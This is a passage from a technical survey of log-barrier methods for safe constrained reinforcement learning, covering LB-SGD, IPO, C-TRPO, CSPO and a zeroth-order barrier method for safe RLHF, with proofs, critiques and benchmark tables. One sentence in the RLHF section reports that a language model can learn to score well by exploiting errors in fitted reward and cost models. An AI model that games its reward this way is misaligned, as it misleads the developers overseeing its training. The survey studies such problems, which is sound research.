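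Without the extended MFCQ, Ni and Kamgarpour can prove only a lower bound on the constraint margins that shrinks exponentially in 1/η. The bound holds because, with accurate gradients, the barrier's value never falls below its starting value, as it would if a margin became too small. The batch size required under this bound grows like e^{4/η}, which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ for η = 0.1, ignoring other constants.

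The theorem limits the expected cost of each policy, but not the cost of each episode. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, consider this insufficient when a single violation can cause damage. Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, keeps the agent inside a set of certified states from which it can return, so that with high probability it never visits an unsafe state. It had no violations in tests on grids and Martian terrain data. But it needs a finite set of states, a known transition function and a known Lipschitz constant for safety across states, whereas LB-SGD works with unknown dynamics and continuous states.

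### Why a local search can find a global optimum

In a CMDP, the return and the costs are linear in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. The problem is therefore a linear program in these frequencies, so every local optimum is global. The non-convexity comes from how the policy's parameters determine the frequencies. A small barrier gradient can therefore be a false sign of near-optimality only if the parameters hardly affect the policy or cannot express the change that would improve it.

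Ni and Kamgarpour turn this idea into a gradient-dominance inequality, which bounds the distance from the best return by the length of a gradient. With π* as the optimal policy,

V_0(π*) − V_0(x) ≤ mη + (√ε_bias/(1 − γ))(1 + Σ η/V_i(x)) + (M_g/μ_F)‖∇B_η(x)‖.

(The paper prints M_h in the last term, but its proof uses the bound on the first derivative, which is M_g.)

The proof uses the advantage A_i(s, a), the gain in V_i from taking action a in state s once and following the current policy afterwards. The difference in value between π* and the current policy is 1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage over the states and actions that π* visits. This identity does not require convexity. The barrier combines the advantages for the return and the constraints, giving constraint i the weight η/V_i, the same multiplier as before. Since π* satisfies every constraint, the constraint terms can add at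 most mη to the gap. The remaining step, showing that a small gradient implies small advantages, requires two assumptions.

**Fisher non-degeneracy** rules out parameters that hardly affect the policy. The Fisher information matrix is

F(x) = E[∇ log π_x(a|s) ∇ log π_x(a|s)ᵀ],

averaged over the states and actions that the current policy visits. Its eigenvalues measure how strongly small parameter changes alter the action probabilities. The standard assumption is that every eigenvalue is at least some μ_F > 0. Softmax policies never satisfy it, because adding the same number to all the parameters of one state changes nothing. For the robot, the eigenvalues are 0 and 2p(1 − p).

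Ni and Kamgarpour therefore require only that the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is at least μ_F. The robot meets this relaxed condition as long as p stays away from 0 and 1. At p = 0.05 the eigenvalue is 0.095 and, with η = 0.5, the barrier's gradient has length 0.11, which is below the stopping threshold of 0.25. The search would stop at its starting policy, whose return is 5.25, although the barrier optimum has a return of 5.5. Gradient dominance allows for this gap because it divides the gradient's length by μ_F.

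**Bounded transfer error** rules out improvements that the parameters cannot express. The proof approximates each advantage by a linear combination of the components of ∇ log π_x, fitted to the states that the current policy visits. The transfer error is the mean squared error of this approximation on the states that π* visits, and ε_bias bounds it from above. The error is zero for a softmax policy with a separate parameter for each state-action pair, but it can be much larger when states share parameters. For example, if one parameter sets the speed in two equally common states, and driving fast helps in one as much as it hurts in the other, the gradient is zero even though changing the speed in either state alone would help.

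According to Ni and Kamgarpour, richer log-linear and neural policies have a smaller transfer error, but their proof shows only that an upper bound on this error falls. Even a small error can make the theorem uninformative. The margins may be as small as cη during the run, so the factor 1 + Σ η/V_i can reach 1 + m/c. With γ = 0.9, one constraint and ℓ = M_g = 1, a root-mean-square error of 0.001 adds about 9 to the bound, even though no return can exceed 10. The "global" guarantee is therefore weak for neural networks unless the transfer error is extremely small.

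### Near-deterministic policies

Softmax policies meet the assumptions best when they are quite random, but good policies usually are not. If every state has an action with probability at least 1 − ε, the eigenvalues of a softmax policy's Fisher matrix add up to at most 4ε + 4ε². Ni and Kamgarpour prove that log-linear and neural softmax policies also stop satisfying the relaxed condition as they approach deterministic policies.

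A finite CMDP with m constraints has an optimal policy that randomises in at most m states. With 36 states and two constraints, such a policy is deterministic in at least 34 states, so μ_F tends to zero as a softmax search approaches it. Ni and Kamgarpour propose keeping the parameters in a bounded set, which keeps μ_F positive but excludes deterministic policies. Their algorithm has no step that enforces the bound.

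The number of samples needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/μ_F⁷, although the sample bound contains only one explicit factor of 1/μ_F. The other six factors come from the choice of η. The bound guarantees an error of order η/μ_F, so the user must set η to about εμ_F to bring the error down to ε. For μ_F = 0.02, 1/μ_F⁷ is about 8 × 10¹¹.

The extended MFCQ fails for a similar reason. Ni and Kamgarpour remark that it holds trivially with a single constraint, but it fails if the constraint's gradient vanishes at the limit, as in the earlier cubic example. Suppose that at each step the robot is in state A or B with equal probability, and that its average cost per step, (p_A + p_B)/2, may not exceed 0.5. Policies at this limit include some with p_A close to 1 and p_B close to 0. The components of the cost gradient are proportional to p_A(1 − p_A) and p_B(1 − p_B), which both approach 0 there,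 so no positive ℓ satisfies the condition. If driving fast earns more reward in A than in B, the optimum is p_A = 1 and p_B = 0.

Here too, the ordinary MFCQ implies the extended one if the parameter set is bounded, because the boundary is then compact. But ℓ may be very small, and the sample bound grows as ℓ^{−6m}. For the one-state robot, tightening the cost limit from 2 to 0.1 moves the boundary from p = 0.2 to p = 0.01 and multiplies ℓ^{−6m} by about 18 million. The user cannot compute ℓ or the distance from the limit within which the condition holds. Ni and Kamgarpour point out that safety does not require knowing that distance, because an η that is too large only keeps the search further from the limits.

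### The number of samples, with and without safety

Gradient dominance also speeds up the search. Each update raises the barrier by an amount of order η²‖∇B_η‖, which the inequality makes at least proportional to the remaining gap in the return. Each update therefore reduces the gap by a fixed fraction, of order μ_F η², until the error terms dominate. With η = ε, the search takes about ε⁻² updates of ε⁻⁴ episodes each, or ε⁻⁶ episodes in total, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the exponent for convex problems and improves on the ε⁻⁷ for finding an approximate KKT point of a general non-convex problem.

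Primal-dual methods may violate constraints during training, but they don't need a safe initial policy, and many need fewer samples than log-barrier methods. Ni and Kamgarpour collect the bounds for several primal-dual algorithms, some of which require a simulator that can restart from any chosen state and action.

| Algorithm | Samples | Guarantee on the constraints | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
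| NPG-PD | ε⁻² | Average violation of order ε | Yes |
| PD-ANPG | ε⁻³ | Average violation of order ε | Yes |
| C-NPG-PDA | ε⁻⁴ | No violation on average | No |
| PD-NAC | ε⁻⁶ | Average violation of order ε | No |
| RPG-PD | ε⁻¹⁴ | Final policy feasible | Yes |
| LB-SGD | ε⁻⁶ | Every policy feasible, with high probability | No |

The closest comparison is with C-NPG-PDA, which also learns without a simulator. LB-SGD's bound is larger by a factor of ε⁻², or 10,000 at ε = 0.01, which Ni and Kamgarpour attribute to safe exploration. However, PD-NAC has the same exponent as LB-SGD without keeping its policies safe, so the exponents also reflect the policy classes and the proofs. The exponents also leave out the other constants, such as a factor of (1 − γ)^{−10−12m} in LB-SGD's bound, which is 10²² for γ = 0.9 and one constraint.

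Most of the primal-dual results concern only the average over all the policies in a run. But according to *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the last policy produced by RPG-PD or a companion method, OPG-PD, converges to the optimum for problems with one constraint.

### The gridworld experiment

Ni and Kamgarpour tested LB-SGD on a six-by-six grid. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.9 and otherwise in a random other direction. Once it reaches the goal, it earns 1 per step. Two groups of cells, in the second and fourth rows, each carry a penalty of −10, and the expected discounted penalty from each group may not fall below −2. The discount factor is 0.7 and the policy is softmax.

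Ni and Kamgarpour compared LB-SGD with RPG-PD and with IPO, which uses the same barrier but a fixed step size. LB-SGD and IPO both used η = 0.01 and 3,000 episodes per update, while RPG-PD used 800 episodes per update. Over ten runs, the reported curves for all three methods stayed within the limits. IPO and RPG-PD needed tuned step sizes to do so, since larger steps could break the constraints. LB-SGD's main practical advantage is that it avoids this tuning, which could be unsafe on a real system, by computing its step sizes from the samples.

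With a well-chosen step size, IPO converged faster than LB-SGD and came closer to the optimal return. LB-SGD did better than RPG-PD. After 4,000 updates, LB-SGD was about 0.02 from the limit, while RPG-PD was still about 0.5 away. Ni and Kamgarpour conclude that LB-SGD uses samples more efficiently, but the comparison shows only that it made faster progress per update, because by then it had used 12 million episodes and RPG-PD 3.2 million. They had also given RPG-PD slightly stricter limits to keep its final policy feasible.

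A margin of 0.02 is also far too small for the theorem's confidence bounds to certify. An episode's total penalty can range from −33.3 to 0. With 3,000 episodes, Hoeffding's inequality, which the proof uses, gives a 95 per cent error bound of about 0.83. The lower bound on the margin would be negative, so the step rule would permit no step. An inequality based on the measured scatter might be much tighter, but it would need its own proof.

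Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that estimation errors can occasionally lead any of the three algorithms, including LB-SGD, to an infeasible policy. Their implementation then returns to an earlier policy, collects more episodes and takes a shorter step.

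## Deep reinforcement learning with log barriers

The gridworld policy needed only a few parameters for each of the 36 cells, but a robot that steers by camera images needs a neural network with hundreds of thousands of parameters. For such a network, nobody knows the smoothness constant in LB-SGD's step rule, the estimates of return and cost are biased, and the theorems about safety and convergence no longer apply. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether log barriers still help.

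Usmanova and colleagues tested LB-SGD at this scale by building it into LAMBDA, an agent that As and colleagues published in 2022. LAMBDA learns a model of its environment from camera images and trains a policy with about 588,400 parameters on episodes that the model generates. These episodes require no real trials and do no harm if they are unsafe, so only the policies that the robot runs in its actual environment have to be feasible. The model also supplies gradients, which are essential with so many parameters because, with function values alone, the factor d² in LB-SGD's measurement bound would be about 3.5 × 10¹¹.

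### Which assumptions fail

Usmanova and colleagues concede that their assumptions about the measurements do not hold here. LAMBDA's model and the networks it uses to predict total reward and cost all make errors, so the estimates are biased and their noise need not be sub-Gaussian. Suppose the cost limit is 25, the model predicts a cost of 20, and the true cost is 26. LB-SGD then uses a margin of 5 even though the policy is already infeasible. As with a biased sensor, averaging does not remove the bias. A valid lower bound on the margin would have to include a bound on the model's error, which nobody has.

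The ELU activation function makes the learned functions smooth. It equals z for positive z and e^z − 1 otherwise, so unlike the common ReLU function, it has no kink at zero. However, ELU doesn't provide a value for M, and it smooths only LAMBDA's approximation of the cost, not the true expected cost.

They say they cannot guarantee the extended MFCQ in general either, but they regard it as satisfied here because the task has only one constraint. The cubic example showed that having only one constraint is not always enough. The last assumption is a safe start, which they create by first training the agent on an easier task.

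### Moving to a harder task in Safety Gym

The experiment uses Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks from 2019. A robot has to reach a goal area while avoiding obstacles, and a single constraint limits its expected cost. The goal area is large in the first stage and smaller in the second, which makes navigation harder. Usmanova and colleagues ran the experiment with all three robots in the suite (Point, Car and Doggo), using five random seeds for each.

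They first tested the assumption of a safe start by running the first-stage policy on the harder task without updating it. The policy stayed within the cost limit for every robot but earned less reward than an agent that kept learning. This confirms the assumption for this pair of tasks, but the test is fairly gentle because the switch changes the size of the goal and not the kind of danger.

They then let the agents continue learning. With LB-SGD, the cost stayed within the limit after the switch for all three robots. With the augmented Lagrangian, LAMBDA's original way of handling constraints, the cost for all three rose rapidly above the limit as soon as the task changed. Usmanova and colleagues explain that the augmented Lagrangian has to learn a new multiplier for the new task.

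The one-variable example shows why this causes a violation. Suppose an augmented Lagrangian method has minimised −x subject to x ≤ 1 and found the correct multiplier, 1. If the objective changes to −2x, the correct multiplier becomes 2. With the old multiplier and a penalty parameter of 0.1, the next minimisation ends at x = 1.1. The multiplier rises to 2 only because of this violation. A barrier with η = 0.1 has its minimum at a margin of 0.1 for the old objective and 0.05 for the new one, so its multiplier doubles without a violation.

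LB-SGD reached a somewhat lower return than the augmented Lagrangian on the harder task. Usmanova and colleagues attribute this to limited exploration. The distance that the barrier keeps from the limit may also contribute.

The difference between the two methods appears with every robot, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment provides much weaker evidence about the probability of a violation. Even if all five runs for a robot are feasible throughout, that probability could still be as high as 45 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

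The third method in the comparison is Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. Each CPO update maximises the predicted return while keeping the predicted cost within the cost limit and the new policy within a trust region, which limits how much it may differ from the old one. CPO learns without a model and needs far more interaction with the environment. Usmanova and colleagues therefore trained it separately on the easy and the hard task, for 10 million steps with Point and Car and 100 million with Doggo, and plotted only the level it finally reached. CPO earned reasonable returns, but its final policies exceeded the cost limit on both tasks with every robot. The results do not show how CPO would behave after a safe start, because it was not switched from one task to the other.

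### A barrier with an ordinary learning rate

Most deep reinforcement learning methods with a log barrier leave out the safe step size. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, introduced an early and influential example, Interior-point Policy Optimization, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2020. It adds a barrier to the objective of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), one of the standard algorithms for training neural-network policies:

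L_IPO(x) = L_CLIP(x) + (1/t) Σ log(d_i − J_i(π_x)),

where J_i is the expected cost and d_i its limit. The parameter t corresponds to 1/η. The PPO objective is

L_CLIP(x) = E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)],

where ρ is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and A is the action's advantage. The function clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops rewarding a good action once its probability has grown by 20 per cent.

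Clipping discourages large changes to the policy, but by the same amount whether the cost margin is 10 or 0.01. The update is an ordinary gradient step with a learning rate that the user chooses, so it can jump past the limit, as the step from 0 to 1.8 did in the one-variable example.

Liu and colleagues prove that the optimum of their objective is within m/t of the constrained optimum. This is the bound mη from the convex case, and it applies to the PPO objective at the end of training, not to the cost of the policies during training. The proof also has a gap, because they infer that the Lagrangian has its minimum at the barrier optimum from the fact that its gradient is zero there. That inference is valid for convex problems but not for neural networks. Ni and Kamgarpour needed Fisher non-degeneracy and a small transfer error to obtain a comparable result.

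In the 2019 experiments, Liu and colleagues averaged ten runs on each of three simulated-robot tasks. IPO earned more reward than CPO in all three and kept the constrained quantity lower. In one task, Point-Gather, the robot collects two apples while avoiding eight bombs, and the limit was an average of 0.1 bombs per episode. When they raised this limit to 1, CPO's average rose to about 1, while IPO's fell to about 0.25. IPO earned almost the same reward as unconstrained PPO.

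An untrained policy collected about 0.8 bombs per episode, above the original limit of 0.1, so training began at an infeasible policy, where the logarithm is undefined. IPO therefore could not keep every policy feasible on this task, whatever its learning rate. A program has to replace the barrier until the cost falls below the limit.

Liu and colleagues say IPO is easier to tune than a primal-dual method because a larger t raises both the return and the cost, so a binary search can find a value of t that satisfies the constraint. But each step of that search is a training run, and a run with too large a t can end with a cost above the limit, so the tuning should be done in a simulator.

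### Barriers that stay finite outside the feasible set

A smoothed barrier handles infeasible policies by replacing the logarithm near the limit with a function that is defined everywhere. *Second-Order Stein Variational Dynamic Optimization* (2024), a paper on planning trajectories, gives a common version. For a margin α and a small threshold a, one constraint contributes

−η log α if α ≥ a,

η[½((2 − α/a)² − 1) − log a] if α < a.

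The two pieces have the same value, slope and curvature at α = a. A simpler version continues the logarithm as a straight line below α = a. The table shows, for η = 0.1 and a = 0.05, how strongly each barrier pushes the search away from the limit.

| Margin α | Plain logarithm, η/α | Linear continuation | Quadratic continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 2 | 3.6 |
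| 0 | undefined | 2 | 4 |
| −0.05 | undefined | 2 | 6 |
| −0.5 | undefined | 2 | 24 |

With smoothing, an infeasible policy still gets a gradient towards the feasible region, so training can begin anywhere and can recover from a violation. The gradient also changes gradually near the limit, so a small error in the measured margin no longer makes it enormous. In practice, LB-SGD truncates small margins at the threshold a, which has the same effect on the search direction as the linear continuation.

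The minimum of the smoothed barrier can be infeasible. Consider minimising −5x subject to x ≤ 1, with η = 0.1 and a = 0.05. The plain barrier has its minimum at x = 0.98, a margin of η/5 = 0.02. The quadratic version has its minimum at x = 1.025, beyond the limit. The linear version has no minimum, because its slope never exceeds 2 and so cannot balance the objective's slope of −5. The quadratic version gives a feasible minimum only if the constraint's multiplier is at most 2η/a, which is 4 here. Reducing a to 0.01 raises this threshold to 20, but it also raises the barrier term's maximum curvature from 40 to 1,000, which calls for a much smaller learning rate.

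LB-SGD's safety guarantee holds for any search direction, so a smoothed barrier with the halving rule would still keep every step feasible from a safe start. In practice, methods with smoothed barriers usually drop both the halving rule and the safe start.

*Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints* (2021) applies a relaxed barrier with a bounded gradient to the states and controls of vehicles. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined the linear version with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses past experience. Their agent, CSAC-LB, applies the smoothed barrier to the cost predicted by an additional network. They report competitive results on simulated control tasks without pre-training, and they also evaluated the method on walking with a physical four-legged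 robot. Because training starts from a policy that is not known to be safe, CSAC-LB cannot guarantee that every policy it runs is feasible.

### Trust regions shaped by a barrier

A barrier in the objective shifts the optimum away from the limit. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, avoid this shift by putting the barrier into the trust region instead. Their method, C-TRPO, builds on Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to limit how much each update changes the policy's action probabilities. C-TRPO adds a term to this divergence that grows as the new policy's cost approaches the limit.

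With a logarithmic barrier, this term is

β[−log(1 − u) − u],

where u is the predicted rise in cost divided by the current margin, and β sets the weight. The term tends to infinity as u approaches 1. If β = 1 and the trust region has a radius of 0.01, an update can use at most 13.5 per cent of the margin, however small the margin is. This resembles LB-SGD's halving rule with a stricter fraction. The difference is that C-TRPO works with a predicted cost and makes no allowance for errors in the prediction.

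In their experiments, Milosevic and colleagues build the term from z log z instead of −log z because z log z performed better, but it protects small margins less. With the same radius, an update can use about 14 per cent of a margin of 1, about 41 per cent of a margin of 0.1 and practically all of a margin of 0.01.

Their safety theorem covers an idealised version of the algorithm that follows exact gradients in infinitely small steps. In this version, a policy that starts in the safe set never leaves it and converges to the best safe policy, provided the parameters can express every policy. For the actual algorithm, they prove only a limit on how much the cost after an update can exceed its predicted value. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a radius of 0.01, this excess can be up to 14 times ε_c, the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state.

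Milosevic and colleagues acknowledge that estimation errors can push the sample-based version of C-TRPO out of the safe set. When this happens, the algorithm ignores the reward and reduces the cost until it falls to 80 per cent of the limit. With a limit of 25, normal updates resume once the cost is at most 20.

They compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a 2023 benchmark suite, training each for 10 million steps with five seeds. They measured the return and the cost regret, which is the sum of all amounts by which the expected cost exceeded the limit during training. C-TRPO's returns were close to the best, and its final cost, averaged over the tasks, was below the limit, whereas CPO's was above it. C-TRPO's cost regret was not zero, but it was clearly lower than that of the other methods with high returns. P3O, a penalty method, had even lower regret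 but also a lower return.

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) shares the concern that explicit penalties lead to suboptimal policies. It also notes that CPO's TRPO update is hard to scale to larger models. C-TRPO uses the same kind of update.

### Returns and violations in a 2026 benchmark

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) provides a more recent comparison on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks. It proposes Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), a primal-dual method that adds a correction whenever the cost exceeds its limit.

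The size of the correction depends on how steeply the cost changes with the parameters. If the cost exceeds its limit by 2 and has a slope of 10, the nearest feasible point is about 0.2 away, but with a slope of 1 it is about 2 away. CSPO is designed to cover a fixed fraction of this distance. The correction is zero for feasible policies, so, unlike a barrier, it acts only after a violation.

The table gives the return over the last 100 training epochs, with the average cost in brackets. The cost limit is 25 in every task, and each value summarises five seeds.

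| Task | C-TRPO | IPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,043 (18.0) | 3,124 (26.6) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| Humanoid | 5,451 (15.9) | 6,270 (30.4) | 6,497 (18.0) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,749 (15.3) | 1,826 (23.8) | 2,008 (15.5) |
| Hopper | 1,597 (23.2) | 186 (27.1) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| Swimmer | 68.2 (16.5) | 45.3 (25.6) | 91.4 (4.8) |
| CarButton | 0.65 (34.8) | 1.13 (34.7) | 0.70 (23.4) |
| CarGoal | 23.1 (28.3) | 27.4 (27.1) | 27.1 (24.0) |
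| PointButton | 6.5 (28.9) | 7.9 (28.6) | 10.2 (24.4) |
| PointGoal | 19.3 (24.8) | 23.4 (27.5) | 23.8 (23.7) |

IPO's final cost was above the limit of 25 in eight of the nine tasks, and in six of them the whole 95 per cent confidence interval was above it. This contradicts the favourable results from 2019, at least for IPO with a single setting. Belouadah and colleagues list one penalty factor for all tasks, whereas Liu and colleagues tuned t for each task.

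C-TRPO stayed well below the limit in most of the locomotion tasks but exceeded it in three of the four navigation tasks. Its average cost over all nine tasks is 22.9, below the limit, so the earlier finding that C-TRPO ends up safe on average does not rule out clear violations in individual tasks.

Belouadah and colleagues count how often CSPO and several methods with multipliers broke the limit during training, which final costs do not show. They do not count violations for IPO or C-TRPO. The methods with multipliers include APPO, which uses an augmented Lagrangian, and PPO-Lag, a primal-dual version of PPO. The last column below is the average count divided by the 500 epochs in a run.

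| Task | Method | Return | Final cost | Epochs above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | APPO | 23.1 | 24.3 | 23% |
| PointGoal | PPO-Lag | 21.8 | 22.0 | 22% |
| PointGoal | CSPO | 23.8 | 23.7 | 13% |
| CarGoal | APPO | 26.0 | 25.0 | 27% |
| CarGoal | PPO-Lag | 27.7 | 26.8 | 28% |
| CarGoal | CSPO | 27.1 | 24.0 | 23% |
| Ant | APPO | 2,961 | 24.5 | 28% |
| Ant | PPO-Lag | 3,134 | 24.3 | 24% |
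| Ant | CSPO | 3,232 | 24.5 | 25% |

These percentages may be too low, because Belouadah and colleagues count violations only after the first 30 per cent of training. But each epoch's cost is an average over a finite batch, so a policy with an expected cost of 24.5 will sometimes measure above 25 by chance. Either way, a method can exceed the limit often during training and still finish just under it. Over all nine tasks, APPO exceeded the limit in 5 to 29 per cent of epochs and PPO-Lag in 6 to 43 per cent. On average, APPO took three to five epochs to return below the limit.

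Neither this benchmark nor the one by Milosevic and colleagues includes LB-SGD. The Safety Gym results for LB-SGD, which first appeared in 2022, are not comparable with these figures because they come from an older suite and warm-started agents. A fair test would start every method from the same feasible policy and count violations from that point.

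## Learning from human judgments with only feasible policies

In the previous two sections, the agents received a number for every reward and cost, but developers who train a language model usually have no such numbers for helpfulness or harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers, and the developers train the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. Dai and colleagues proposed Safe RLHF in 2023 because helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. They collect separate judgments of each, fit a reward model to the helpfulness judgments and a cost model to the harmlessness judgments, and use both to train the language model. The fitted models make errors, and the language model can learn to produce answers that score well because of those errors.

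Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, estimate the policy gradient without fitting a reward model. They run the current policy and a slightly perturbed copy, ask people to compare the results, and use the votes to estimate how much the expected return has changed. They then divide that change by the size of the perturbation to get a slope. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add a harmlessness constraint and a multiplier. Their method, ZPGPD-HF, bounds the constraint violation only on average over the run.

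Chen and colleagues want to show the judges answers only from feasible policies. Their method, Zeroth-Order Log-Barrier Policy Gradient (ZO-LBPG), maximises the expected helpfulness V_0(x) subject to V_i(x) ≥ b_i, where V_i is the expected harmlessness of kind i and b_i is its threshold. The margin is α_i(x) = V_i(x) − b_i. The safe starting policy could be a fine-tuned model that already meets every threshold with some margin.

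The perturbed copies must be feasible because the judges read their answers too. If the current policy has a margin of 0.05 and a copy's harmlessness is 0.1 lower than the policy's, the copy is infeasible even if no update crosses the limit. Ni and Kamgarpour, who observed rewards, needed no perturbed policies.

### Turning votes into margins

A link function σ gives the probability of an answer as a function of the difference in return. The most common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Zhang and Ying explain that this model follows from assuming that each judge adds a private random amount, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the value of each option and picks the higher total. If the amounts are normally distributed instead, the result is the similar probit model.

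ZO-LBPG uses two kinds of human judgment. In a pairwise judgment, the judge prefers episode 1 to episode 0 with probability σ(R_1 − R_0), where R is the return. In an absolute judgment, the judge calls a single episode harmless with probability σ(R − b_i), as if comparing it with an imaginary episode whose return equals the threshold b_i.

Each update begins with absolute judgments. The method runs N_c episodes with the current policy, asks M_c judges whether each one is harmless, and inverts the link function to estimate how far the episode's harmlessness is above the threshold. If 73 of 100 judges call an episode harmless, the estimate is about ln(0.73/0.27) = 1.0. The method averages these estimates over all the episodes to get the estimated margin.

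The inverse link gives an infinite value when a panel is unanimous. Earlier methods avoid this by cutting off extreme vote shares, whereas Chen and colleagues extend the inverse link with a straight line beyond the largest share that the range of returns allows. This lets them prove that the systematic error shrinks as 1/M_c instead of 1/√M_c. The faster rate matters because running more episodes does not remove this error. For example, if returns can differ by up to 6.67 and an episode is truly 0.3 above the threshold, the average reading is about 0.40 with eight judges and 0.305 with 64. Small panels therefore overstate positive margins, which is dangerous because it makes a policy look safer than it is.

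LB-SGD divides by the average measured margin in the barrier's gradient, while ZO-LBPG divides by the margin's lower confidence bound. With η = 0.05, a measured margin of 0.2 and a confidence width of 0.1, using the lower bound increases the strength of the push away from the limit from 0.25 to 0.5. This lowers the return because the search settles further from the limit, at a distance of roughly η/λ plus the confidence width, where λ is the constraint's multiplier.

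### Paired episodes with the same random seed

For the gradients, the method draws N random directions v_n of length 1 and runs one perturbed copy, x + μv_n, for each. Judges compare its episode with an episode of the current policy, once for helpfulness and once for each kind of harmlessness. The gradient estimate is

(d/μ) (1/N) Σ z_n v_n,

where z_n is the return difference inferred from the votes and d the number of parameters.

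The two episodes of a pair use the same sequence of random numbers. Suppose the current policy chooses between two words with probabilities 0.60 and 0.40, and the copy with 0.62 and 0.38. Each picks the first word if a random number between 0 and 1 is below its probability for that word. With a shared number, they choose differently only if the number is between 0.60 and 0.62, so they agree 98 per cent of the time. With independent numbers, they would choose different words almost half the time.

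When the two episodes share a seed, the probability that they differ at all is at most proportional to μ, and so is the mean square of their return difference. For independent episodes, this mean square stays roughly constant as μ shrinks. Since the estimator multiplies the variance of the return difference by d²/μ², sharing the seed reduces the estimator's variance from order d²/μ² to order d²/μ. The two-point feedback described earlier would reduce it further, because the difference itself then shrinks in proportion to μ.

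A shared seed doesn't reduce the judges' noise. When two answers are identical, each judge in effect tosses a coin, and the difference inferred from 64 judges has a typical error of 0.25, which the estimator multiplies by d/μ. A program could detect identical answers and record a difference of zero without using the judges, but ZO-LBPG as published sends every pair to them.

### Why each pair has its own direction

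ZPGPD-HF draws one direction v per update and uses it for all N pairs, so even with perfect judges and unlimited pairs, its gradient estimate is d⟨g, v⟩v, where g is the true gradient. The estimate is correct on average over many updates, but its typical error in a single update is √(d − 1) times the length of g, or 4.1 times for d = 18. More pairs do not reduce this error, because they all measure the slope along v. With 1,024 independent directions, the error from the choice of directions falls to 0.13 times the length of g.

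Chen and colleagues conclude that an estimate from a shared direction v cannot certify an update. This is true for their confidence bound, which covers the whole gradient. A method that moved only along v could still certify its step, because the pairs directly measure each constraint's slope along v. But it could not follow the barrier's gradient, so it might fail to move away from a nearby limit.

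The update itself uses LB-SGD's two caps on the step size.

### The guarantee and its price in judgments

The safety theorem assumes a safe initial policy, the extended MFCQ, large enough batches and a perturbation size μ of at most cη/(2L), where L is the Lipschitz constant. Then, with probability at least 1 − Tδ over T updates, every updated policy has margins of at least cη and every perturbed copy has margins of at least cη/2. The copies do not need separate confidence bounds, because moving a distance μ changes a margin by at most μL. Under Ni and Kamgarpour's further assumptions, the final policy is close to the best feasible one.

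Reaching accuracy ε takes about ε⁻² updates. The table omits constants and logarithms.

| Purpose | Episodes per update | Judges per question | Total episodes | Total judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margins | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻² | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻⁸ |
| Gradients | d³ε⁻³ | d²ε⁻² | d³ε⁻⁵ | d⁵ε⁻⁷ |

The totals are thus ε⁻⁶ + d³ε⁻⁵ episodes and ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷ judgments. Chen and colleagues stress that the leading terms do not depend on d and that ε⁻⁶ matches Ni and Kamgarpour's rate with observed rewards. But these terms dominate only when ε is very small. With eight parameters, ε has to be below 0.002 for the episodes and below 0.00003 for the judgments. At ε = 0.1, the second term in the count of judgments is more than 3,000 times the first, and with a million parameters its factor d⁵ is 10³⁰.

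The link function adds a large hidden constant because, when nearly all judges agree, a small change in the vote share corresponds to a large change in the inferred return. The steepest slope of the inverse Bradley–Terry link is about e^(1/(1−γ)), and the number of episodes needed to estimate the margins grows with the square of this slope. That square is about 620,000 for γ = 0.85 and 10⁸⁷ for γ = 0.99.

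The dimension enters only through the perturbations, which may be avoidable. If judges compare two independent episodes of the current policy, the gradient can be estimated by multiplying the inferred return difference by half the difference between the episodes' sums of ∇ log π. The mean of this product is exactly the gradient if the inferred differences are right on average, because each episode's return is independent of the other's sum, which has mean zero. This estimator needs the derivatives of the policy's log-probabilities, which a language model provides, but it needs no perturbed copies of the policy and has no factor d/μ. The experiments with ZO-LBPG do not include it.

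### A synthetic test with three constraints

Chen and colleagues first generated a random CMDP with six states, three actions, three harmlessness constraints and γ = 0.85. A softmax policy for it has 18 parameters. They made harmlessness partly the opposite of helpfulness, so the best unconstrained policy violates all three limits. That policy has a return of 5.88, while the best feasible return is 5.31. ZO-LBPG and ZPGPD-HF both started from the uniformly random policy, which has a return of 3.87 and a smallest margin of 0.26.

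Each judge's answer was simulated as a coin toss with a Bradley–Terry probability. In the low-noise setting, each update used 2,048 episodes for the margins, 1,024 pairs for the gradients and 64 judges per question. The high-noise setting used 512 episodes, 256 pairs and eight judges per question. Each method ran for 2,000 updates with ten random seeds.

| Method | Noise | Infeasible updated policies | Worst margin, updated policies | Worst margin, perturbed copies | Final gap in return |
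|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | Low | 0% | 0.081 | 0.052 | 0.58 |
| ZO-LBPG | High | 0% | 0.127 | 0.048 | 0.93 |
| ZPGPD-HF | Low | 66.6% | −0.118 | −0.192 | 0.08 |
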